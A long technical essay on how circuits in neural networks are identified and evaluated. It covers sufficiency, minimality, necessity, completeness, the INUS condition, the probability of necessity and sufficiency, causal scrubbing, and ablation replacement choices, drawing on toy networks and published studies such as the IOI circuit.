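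They tried this on a digit-recognition network with 31 neurons, using blocking sets of up to three. In some runs, the size of the circuit from greedy removal matched this lower bound, so greedy removal had found a smallest circuit. The hitting-set search was the slowest of the methods they compared.

The algorithm identifies blocking sets by removing a set from the full network and checking whether the answer changes, a shortcut that is valid only if sufficiency is monotonic. In the XOR network under the original test, removing v2 alone changes the answer, so the shortcut would count {v2} as a blocking set, even though {v1} is sufficient without v2. It would also count {v1}, {v3}, {v4} and {v5} as blocking sets, and the smallest set that intersects all five is again {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. The smallest true blocking sets are {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}, and the smallest set that intersects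 both is {v1}, which is the correct result.

### How hard the search is

All these methods are either slow or limited in what they guarantee, and Adolfi and colleagues give reasons to think this is unavoidable. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, networks of neurons in successive layers, like the MLP blocks in a transformer. Their local problems involve finding a circuit that matches the model on one given input, and their global problems involve finding one that matches it on every possible input.

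| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal one of at most a given size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal one of any size | left open | left open |
| Find a quasi-minimal one of any size | polynomial time | left open |
| Find a necessary circuit of at most a given size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
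| Count the subset-minimal circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

A problem is usually called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can at least check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

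The proof for local sufficient circuits uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of people includes k who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a network from the group. One layer has a neuron for each person, and the next has a neuron for each pair who know each other, which fires only if both people's neurons fire. The output neuron fires if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons do. For k = 3, the smallest possible sufficient circuit has eight neurons: three people, three pairs, the input and the output. A circuit that small exists only if three people all know each other, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

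Assuming that NP and Σ₂ᵖ are different, the global version is strictly harder, because even checking a circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every possible input. It is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of deciding whether some choice works in every case. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere. If P equalled NP, both versions could be solved in polynomial time.

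Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can even get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit size. Counting the minimal circuits, which would show how many rival explanations to expect, is harder still.

A quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, takes little computation to find. A binary search puts the components in order and removes the first half. If the rest is sufficient, the search tries removing more; if not, it tries removing fewer. It keeps halving the range until it finds a number of components that can be removed while the rest stays sufficient, but where removing the next one makes the rest insufficient. That next component is the breaking point. For the roughly 32,000 connections of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. One greedy pass takes 32,000, and repeated passes could take around 500 million in the worst case.

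Halving takes few tests because it guarantees little. On the XOR network, halving with v1 first in the order returns the whole network, with v1 as its breaking point. If v6 comes first and v1 last, it returns {v1, v2, v3} after two tests, which happens to be smaller than the five-component circuit that greedy removal finds. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. They think this explains why its circuits often contain superfluous parts and vary so much with the task and the settings.

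### Which results still stand

The results so far on finding exact solutions assume P ≠ NP. Adolfi and colleagues also ask whether the problem becomes easier when some parameter, such as the depth of the network or the size of the circuit, is small. Trying every circuit of k neurons in a network of n takes roughly nᵏ tests, which is impractical even for modest k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c doesn't depend on k and f can be any computable function. The number of steps may grow very quickly with k, but for any particular k it grows only moderately with the size of the network.

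They show that finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, even when the depth, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all parameters. The problem is therefore at least as hard as finding a clique of size k, with k as the parameter. The network used in the reduction from the clique problem has only four layers, so making models shallow doesn't help. But concluding that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists requires assuming that FPT ≠ W[1], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems*, a set of lecture slides, also says that P ≠ NP is not enough to build the theory on.

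One reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum note in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that ETH implies that the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

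In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted ETH with a proof checked by computer in the language Lean. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic (2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The parameterised results for circuits lose the support of ETH, but the refutation doesn't overturn them, because Adolfi and colleagues assumed FPT ≠ W[1] directly. ETH would have implied that the clique problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm, but refuting ETH doesn't settle whether one exists. The lecture slides list other starting points for the theory, including the assumption that no such algorithm exists.

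The new algorithm for 3-SAT takes less than exponential time but not polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open and the results that rest on P ≠ NP are unaffected. One could use the algorithm to search for local circuits, because any NP-complete problem can be translated into 3-SAT. But the translation can produce far more variables than the network has neurons, which could cancel the gain in speed.

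These hardness results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to search than one designed to encode cliques. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that translating the search into satisfiability problems lets researchers use existing solvers, which often do well in practice.

### Is a smaller circuit more likely to be right?

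Even if the smallest circuit were easy to find, it isn't obvious that we should prefer it. Hadad and colleagues say that smaller circuits are, by common convention, considered more interpretable. Adolfi and colleagues want circuits that give short descriptions and let people make predictions and interventions. These are reasons a small circuit is useful to a reader, but they don't imply that it describes the network more accurately.

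A stronger argument starts from the idea that models may implement their abilities in small subnetworks, which Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis. If this is true, a large circuit for a simple task probably includes idle parts, and removing them brings the circuit closer to the real mechanism. But researchers who search for the smallest sufficient circuit can't then cite the small circuits they find as support for the hypothesis.

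A small circuit is also less likely to pass by luck, but only if it was chosen in advance. A search selects from an enormous number of candidates. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, for example. Testing the selected circuit on new prompts guards against a fluke of the original prompts, but not against a set of heads that can do the task in isolation and does something else when the whole model is running.

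Accepting only the smallest circuit can mean choosing arbitrarily between correct descriptions of a network. We described the XOR network as one component that supplies the answer and two pairs that cancel. But the pair {v2, v4} gives x2, and so does {v3, v5}, so we can also describe the network as three routes to x2, with output x2 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x2 = x2. Both descriptions are correct. Choosing {v1} because it is smallest favours the first, although nothing in the network itself is a reason to prefer it. In network A the choice is even more arbitrary, since the two smallest circuits are the same size and each leaves out a route that fired.

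The IOI circuit raises the same difficulty in a real model. The reduced circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers, matched the model's performance more closely than the full circuit did. Anyone who accepts only the smallest sufficient circuit would have to prefer the reduced one. Wang and colleagues preferred the full circuit because it includes heads that affect the model's behavior, some of them only when other heads fail.

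The lower grades of minimality are more plausibly evidence of a faithful explanation. If removing a component never changes the result, whatever else we ablate, we have good reason to leave it out of the explanation, as with v6. Wang and colleagues tested for such components. Choosing the smallest circuit goes further, but mostly for the sake of simplicity, and the choice depends on what we count. The subject–verb agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found has few neurons but many connections.

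A small circuit can still lead to evidence indirectly, because people can work out what it should do. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit was simple enough for them to predict which inputs the full model would get wrong. Those predictions succeeded, which is better evidence for their explanation than the number of neurons in the circuit.

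## The case for requiring that the answer depend on the circuit

The smallest sufficient circuit can leave out a part of the network that was working, as {r1} leaves out r2 in network A. Wang and colleagues consider a similar model, with two identical circuits joined by an OR gate. They want an explanation to include both circuits, because the model uses both.

This requirement rests on the idea that explaining an event means naming what it depended on. The philosopher J. L. Mackie put such dependence at the centre of our ordinary idea of a cause. On his account, as the University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarise it, x is necessary in the circumstances for y if x and y are distinct events that both occurred, and y would not have occurred without x.

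Dependence also matters to anyone who wants to change a model. Developers who want network A to stop giving its answer will fail if they disable only the sufficient circuit {r1}, because r2 will still produce that answer.

Real searches leave out such routes because most searches use noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces the values of connections with those from a corrupted prompt. In network A, noising r1 changes nothing. Denoising does the reverse, starting from a corrupted run and restoring the connections' normal values. Restoring either route in A brings the answer back, so denoising detects both. Network B needs both routes, so noising detects both and denoising detects neither.

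Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small and combined the results, using three search methods, three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size. When the circuits ran alone, however, the combined ones were about as faithful as the ordinary ones. They concede this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Defenders of the necessity view would say this result shows a fault in the faithfulness score, which does not drop when a circuit lacks those routes.

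### Three versions of the demand

Researchers can demand necessity of each component in the circuit (single-component necessity) or only of the circuit as a whole (whole-circuit necessity). Wang and colleagues proposed a broader requirement, completeness, which says that the circuit and the full network should keep matching when the same components are ablated in both:

incompleteness score = |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

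F is again the mean logit difference, measured on the circuit C or the full model M, and K is any set of components in C. For a complete circuit, the score should be small for every K. If K is empty, the score is the gap between the circuit and the model, so a complete circuit must be sufficient. If K is the whole circuit, the score is the gap between the model without the circuit and a model with everything ablated, so a complete circuit must also be necessary as a whole.

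Many researchers now use "completeness" only for this last case. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating every component under study. Here the word has the meaning that Wang and colleagues gave it.

The requirements give different verdicts on the two toy networks.

| Network and circuit | Sufficient | Every component necessary | Whole circuit necessary | Complete |
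|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, {r1} | yes | no | no | no |
| A, {r1, r2} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B, {r1} | no | yes | yes | no |
| B, {r1, r2} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In network A, {r1} is incomplete because ablating r1 leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full network still produces the answer. In network B, {r1} is incomplete because it can't produce the answer even before anything is ablated. Of the four properties, only completeness holds for the pair and fails for the single route in both networks.

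A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and found only small incompleteness scores for the IOI circuit. They then built subsets one component at a time, choosing each addition to make the score as large as possible. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

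The reduced IOI circuit, which omits the backup and negative name movers, did badly on the completeness test even for random subsets and whole classes of heads. The test therefore revealed an omission that the faithfulness score had not. But the worst-case search gave similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits, so the full circuit is also incomplete.

Niels and Iván object that the definition considers only removals from the circuit, not additions. In one of their examples, component A does the task, and two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Oddly, the circuit {A, +1} fails the completeness test but passes once +1 is removed.

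A complete circuit can also omit parts that the answer depends on, as in the XOR network from the previous section. Ablating v2 changes the full network's output, but {v1} is complete because the circuit and the network both give x2 when K is empty and both give 0 when v1 is ablated. The circuits {v2, v4} and {v3, v5} are complete too. This happens because the output simply combines the components, so ablating K changes the circuit and the network in the same way. The same is true if components add independently to a logit difference, since F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K) then equals F(C) − F(M) for every K. Completeness is stricter than sufficiency only when components interact, as they do at a threshold.

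### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues avoided the search over subsets by turning the requirements into statistical tests, which they applied to six circuits. Two were in synthetic models, whose circuits were known because the program Tracr had compiled the models from code. One model reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in its input. Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in much smaller transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

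The paper has three strict tests. The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. Each should score higher on about half the prompts, and the circuit fails if there is good evidence that the true share is more than 10 percentage points from 50%. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains still vary with the intact model's scores. If they do, some information about the task remains outside the circuit. The minimality test compares removing a connection from the circuit with removing one from a random path added to the circuit. A connection counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than most of these random removals.

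| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from a real language model failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

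Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test produced no good evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real failure. Independence is also not quite the same as necessity. If the rest of the network answered perfectly every time, its score would be constant and therefore independent of everything. In network A, {r1} would pass the independence test even though removing it changes nothing.

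The paper also has two milder tests that compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. In the partial necessity test, ablating the circuit should do more damage than ablating at least 90% of random circuits of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model.

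The damage from removing a circuit can be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues found that ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit with replacement values from a corrupted prompt changed the score more than ablating the whole model did. Ablating everything gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, whereas ablating part of the model mixes two runs, and the result may be further from the original output. The pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

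### Working parts that look unnecessary

Single-component necessity fails whenever two parts can do the same job. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the Notre Dame notes list it among the problems for Mackie's idea of necessity in the circumstances. If every component of an explanation must be necessary on its own, neither route in network A is part of the explanation, so the answer has none.

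Language models contain similar cases. Chen and colleagues tested the OR gates they had identified by removing connections into the same component, and found that removing one had little effect on the output. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. The name movers in the IOI circuit also look unnecessary, because backup components can replace them.

Whole-circuit necessity avoids the problem if the circuit includes every alternative, but a researcher has to find the alternatives first.

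### Parts that every task needs

A component can also be necessary without explaining much about the answer. A house fire depends on oxygen, but oxygen does not explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not.

Li and Subramani measured how often circuits have this fault. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and the easy and hard halves of a set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, a search method ranked all the attention heads and MLP blocks, and the top 10% became the circuit for that prompt. The circuit for the task consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

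They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so they compared the result with that of ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. At this size, ablating the task circuit did clearly more damage on every task except Boolean logic, so most of the circuits were necessary by the usual standard.

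Next, they ablated the circuits of the other tasks:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

With EAP-IG as the search method, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points. On average, ablating the circuit for a different task, such as addition, hurt performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their average values instead of zeros.

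The circuits mostly consisted of the same parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text, so it is unlikely to be specific to one task. Li and Subramani drew their random control from outside the circuit, so it could not reveal this problem. Removing a circuit full of general-purpose parts will easily do more damage than removing a random set that excludes them. Shi and colleagues' easier test of partial necessity has the same weakness.

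Excluding the components shared by two circuits did not generally isolate a task-specific mechanism. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and ablated only the components that one task had and the other lacked. For most tasks, this hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception, as ablating its own components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

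Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for relevance patching. But they varied from prompt to prompt. Under EAP-IG, the neurons in the task circuit made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for a single prompt, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

Defenders of necessity can reply that the answers really did depend on the shared MLP blocks. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that reusing general-purpose parts may help models generalise. This reply seems right, but it means necessity can't be the whole standard. An explanation of why the model wrote "Mary" should also identify what led it to write "Mary" rather than "John", and a part that every task needs may not be what made that difference.

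### Why removal often fails to separate circuits

Researchers usually test whether a whole circuit is necessary by ablating it and scoring its complement, the rest of the model. A low score counts in the circuit's favour, but almost every circuit seems to get one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ablating the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0.0% in 69 of their 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

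Removing a few connections can break a behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* ablated connections in order of importance, and in four models the faithfulness ratio fell below 0.1 after only 20 were ablated. The sufficient circuits for the same behaviour were often large. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test because it contains a few vital connections, whatever else it includes or omits. The whole network passes both the removal test and the sufficiency test.

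Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, compared the two tests on circuits for single prompts. The usual ratio becomes unstable on single prompts, because the model sometimes does nearly as well on the corrupted prompt as on the real one. They therefore defined a score that stays between 0 and 1:

NDF = 1 − min( |L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)|, 1 )

NDF stands for normalized deviation faithfulness. L is the performance measure, q is the prompt and q′ is its corrupted version. On one exam question, the model scored −0.04 on the prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual ratio was above 2, but the NDF was 0 because the circuit's score was further than the corrupted run's from the model's score on the prompt.

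Wu and Barez also improved the search by using EAP-IG to find one circuit from the prompt and up to nine from paraphrases, then keeping the one with the highest NDF. On exam questions, circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections scored about 0.6 on average. Ordinary EAP-IG matched that score only with about 200,000 connections.

The complement scores showed no such difference. They were low for all the search methods, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on the multiple-choice questions, which is about what random circuits score. Wu and Barez take this as evidence that their circuits are necessary. They also explain that a low complement score doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones, because low scores for both a circuit and its complement mean only that neither can do the task alone. For example, if we split Network B into {r1} and {r2}, each half has a complement score of 0 and also scores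 0 when it runs alone.

Another of their experiments suggests that the sufficiency score can help find what the model depends on. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, they took the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF and identified gender-related features in each. Setting the features from the best circuits to zero reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The reduction per feature was also about five times as large, so the best circuits did not do better merely by containing more gender features.

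### Necessary parts of sufficient conditions

Sufficiency and necessity fail in different ways, so a natural standard would use both. Philosophers had such a standard long before anyone studied neural network circuits. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since the fire could have started another way. It was also not sufficient, because it needed other conditions, such as something flammable nearby. But together with those conditions it was sufficient, and without it they would not have caused the fire.

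Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. "Necessary" here means only that the rest of the set would not be sufficient without it, so Strevens (2007) says "non-redundant" instead. A cause must be "at least" an INUS condition, in the wording of a University of Idaho course handout, *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004). "At least" also admits causes that are sufficient by themselves or that belong to the only sufficient set.

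A component meets this standard if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient circuit. In network B, the only minimal sufficient circuit is {r1, r2}, so both routes qualify. In network A, {r1} and {r2} are each minimal and sufficient, so both routes qualify again. In the XOR network, v1 to v5 qualify and the idle v6 does not. The standard therefore includes redundant components but not useless ones. However, a complete list of qualifying components requires finding every minimal sufficient circuit, and even counting these circuits is intractable in the worst case.

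For a single event, Mackie also requires that the cause and the conditions it needed were present, and that no other sufficient condition was present. This correctly identifies r1, not r2, as the cause of the answer in network C, where r2 is inactive unless r1 fails. But it doesn't solve the problem of overdetermination in network A, where two sufficient conditions were present at once, so neither route counts as the cause.

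### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Tian and Pearl, with precise definitions of necessary and sufficient causes as probabilities. If we treat "the circuit is running" as the cause and "the network answers" as the effect, the definitions that *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) gives become:

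PN = P(no answer if the circuit were ablated, given that it is running and the network answers)

PS = P(answer if the circuit were running, given that it is ablated and the network does not answer)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the network would answer with the circuit running and would not answer with it ablated. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) describes it as a weighted sum:

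PNS = PN × P(running, answer) + PS × P(ablated, no answer)

To apply this to a single route, we have to specify how often the other runs. Suppose r2 runs with probability p, independently of r1.

| Proposed cause | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 in network A | 1 − p | 1 | 1 − p |
| r1 in network B | 1 | p | p |
| Both routes together, in either network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In network A, r1 makes a difference only when r2 is off, which has probability 1 − p. In network B, it makes a difference only when r2 is on. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary necessity test, with the rest of the network intact, and setting it to 0 gives the sufficiency test, with the complement ablated. (PS in A is undefined at p = 1, because the network then always gives an answer, and PN in B is undefined at p = 0.) The PNS of r1 therefore depends on p, so using it to decide between the two tests requires choosing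 p first. Treating both routes as one unit avoids this choice, and the pair gets a perfect score in both networks.

In medicine or economics, researchers usually can't observe what would have happened to the same case under the other condition. They can only calculate bounds on these probabilities, and critics have complained that the bounds are too wide to be useful. But someone studying a neural network can run the same prompt with and without the circuit. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) still searches for explanations by optimising a lower bound on PNS, and also tests versions that optimise PN or PS alone.

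### Causal scrubbing

The standards so far test which parts of a model belong in an explanation, but not what those parts are said to do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a method that tests both. A hypothesis consists of a simple program, a graph of the model, and a mapping from each step of the program to a part of the model. The method replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

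In the post's example, a model receives several numbers. According to the hypothesis, one part checks whether the first number is above 3, another checks whether the second is, and a later part combines the results with OR. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 both times. If the hypothesis is right, we can copy the first part's activation from one run to the other without harm. Parts outside the hypothesis can take values from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows.

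Suppose each route in the toy networks fires on a random half of inputs, independently of the other. The table shows how often the scrubbed network gives the same output as the original.

| Hypothesis | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes matter | 100% | 100% |
| Only r1 matters | 75% | 75% |
| Neither route matters | 62.5% | 62.5% |

To test the hypothesis that only r1 matters, causal scrubbing gives r2 its value from a random input. This can change the output in A only when r1 is silent, and in B only when r1 fires. In both networks, the output is wrong on a quarter of inputs. In A, r1 alone passes the ordinary sufficiency test but fails causal scrubbing, because on some inputs r2 fires and r1 does not. But if we use only inputs on which both routes fire, the replacements change nothing, and even the hypothesis that neither route matters scores 100%.

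Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They proposed that some heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets and check that the sequence starts with an opening one, while another head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Two partly detailed versions of this explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance. A version that combined all the details recovered 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. For a model that continues repeated sequences, the standard explanation recovered only 35%. A version that allowed information to flow along several more paths recovered 86%.

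It isn't clear how good 86% is. One of the method's authors later commented on the post that they did not really know what such numbers meant. In another comment, an author said the method had helped convince the group to stop working on interpretability by making existing explanations look unimpressive.

A high score can also be misleading. If a hypothesis leaves out parts that work against the right answer, the scrubbed model may do better than it should, which hides the omission. The method also doesn't penalise unnecessary detail, since a hypothesis that every part of the model matters exactly as it stands permits no replacements that could lower the score. In these respects the method is still mainly a test of sufficiency. A reader asked whether it could also make replacements that should change the behaviour, and check that they do. The reply was that such replacements might put the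 model in a state so unusual that a correct explanation would fail the test.

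## How the score changes with what replaces the rest of the network

Causal scrubbing replaces activations only with others that the model produced on real inputs. Other tests use zeros, averages or specially trained values, and the same circuit can pass with one kind of replacement and fail with another.

In network B, which answers only if both routes fire, the score for r1 depends on what replaces r2. Suppose r1 fires on half of all inputs. To test whether r1 alone is sufficient, we have to replace r2 with something. The table shows how often the ablated network then agrees with the original, first if r2 fires on every input, and then if it fires on 80% of them, independently of r1.

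| Value in place of r2 | r2 always fires | r2 fires on 80% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 60% |
| Its average | 100% | 60% |
| Its value on a random input | 100% | 84% |
| The best constant | 100% | 90% |

If r2 always fires, it adds 1 on every input. Replacing r2 with its average or a random value keeps that 1, so r1 passes. Replacing it with zero removes the 1, so the network never answers. If r2 fires on 80% of inputs, its average is 0.8, a value r2 never contributes on any input. The total is then at most 1.8, which is below the threshold, so the network never answers.

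### What each replacement leaves in place

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including what is the same for every input. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If later layers rely on a constant contribution from a head, zeroing that head disturbs them even though the constant carries no information about the current input.

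An average preserves whatever its inputs have in common, so the choice of inputs determines what information it removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the same templates as the IOI prompts but had three different names. Those averages can still indicate that a name should come next. Gao and colleagues averaged over general training text, which removes much more. They also considered a stricter requirement that allows an ablated node to take any value it has on training text, and found it much harder to satisfy. They acknowledge that averages can put a model in a state it would not otherwise reach, but say that averages lead to much more complete circuits than patching does.

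Resampling replaces a component's value with its value on another input. The new value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a model that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues set every component to its average, the model was right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. When they used values from a prompt about someone who plays a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values led the model to name the other sport. A published circuit for the task also scored 0% under this test. The researchers who found it were looking for where the model recalls the sport, not for a complete circuit, so Miller and colleagues don't fault them for the result.

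Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two effects. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that misleads it, either by making one input look like another or by contradicting what the remaining components say. A test of importance should measure only deletion, so they ask how well the model could possibly do without the component. Their answer is to replace the component's value with the constant

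a\* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_a(x), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M_a(x) is its output with the component set to a, and L is a measure of the difference between them. E is the average over inputs.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do better than a\*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the 80% case above, resampling sets r2 to 1 four times out of five, which gives 90% agreement, and to 0 the rest of the time, which gives 60%. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

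On IOI, the loss from optimally ablating a typical single component was 11% of the loss from zeroing it, 18% of the loss from resampling it and 33% of the loss from averaging it. If Li and Janson are right, most of the damage measured with the other methods is spoofing. The best circuit of 1,000 connections also had a lower KL divergence with optimal constants, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampled values.

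Li and Janson also compared the hand-built IOI circuit with the best circuits their search found. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower. With the other replacements, even smaller circuits had a KL divergence about 85% lower. They take the smaller gap with optimal constants as support for their method, since people built the IOI circuit from a careful study of the model. That argument assumes the hand-built circuit is nearly right, which the statistical tests of Shi and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

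Optimal ablation also favors the circuit. The constant carries no information about the current prompt, but it can supply anything that helps on all prompts, such as the information that a name comes next. In network B, the best constant for r2 is 1, as if r2 always fired. A good score therefore means that the circuit can do the task when the rest of the network is replaced by the most helpful constants, a condition the model itself may never produce.

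### Retests of published circuits

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

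Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they ablated whole heads when they measured that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Keeping two heads also keeps the connection between them, whether or not it is in the circuit, so they had tested a larger circuit than the one they described. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit recovered close to 150% of the logit difference.

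| Change to the IOI test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections, not heads | much higher |
| Use resampled values, not averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the wrong name first | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

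Depending on the combination of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The effects also varied between circuits. Limiting the circuit's heads to their stated token positions raised the score for IOI but lowered it in a small model that completes Python documentation.

The effect in the last row of the table is purely arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% by the original method. Averaging the recovery on each prompt, 75% on the first and 200% on the second, gives 137.5%.

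Scores varied widely between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points. The most extreme scores probably come from prompts where the model's own logit difference is close to zero, but this is less likely to explain the spread in the middle half. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

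### Does the ablation define the task?

Some of the choices that distinguish these tests can be right or wrong. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections, and that those who specify token positions should respect those positions. But they think there is often no correct replacement value, and they use a model with a known program to explain why.

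In the Tracr network that computes the proportion of x's in its input, one connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the token positions from it. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves them and a sufficient circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation removes them, so the circuit must include it. Conmy and colleagues graded three search methods that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to miss parts of it. Miller and colleagues later changed two of the methods to work with connections and graded all three against the resampling circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly.

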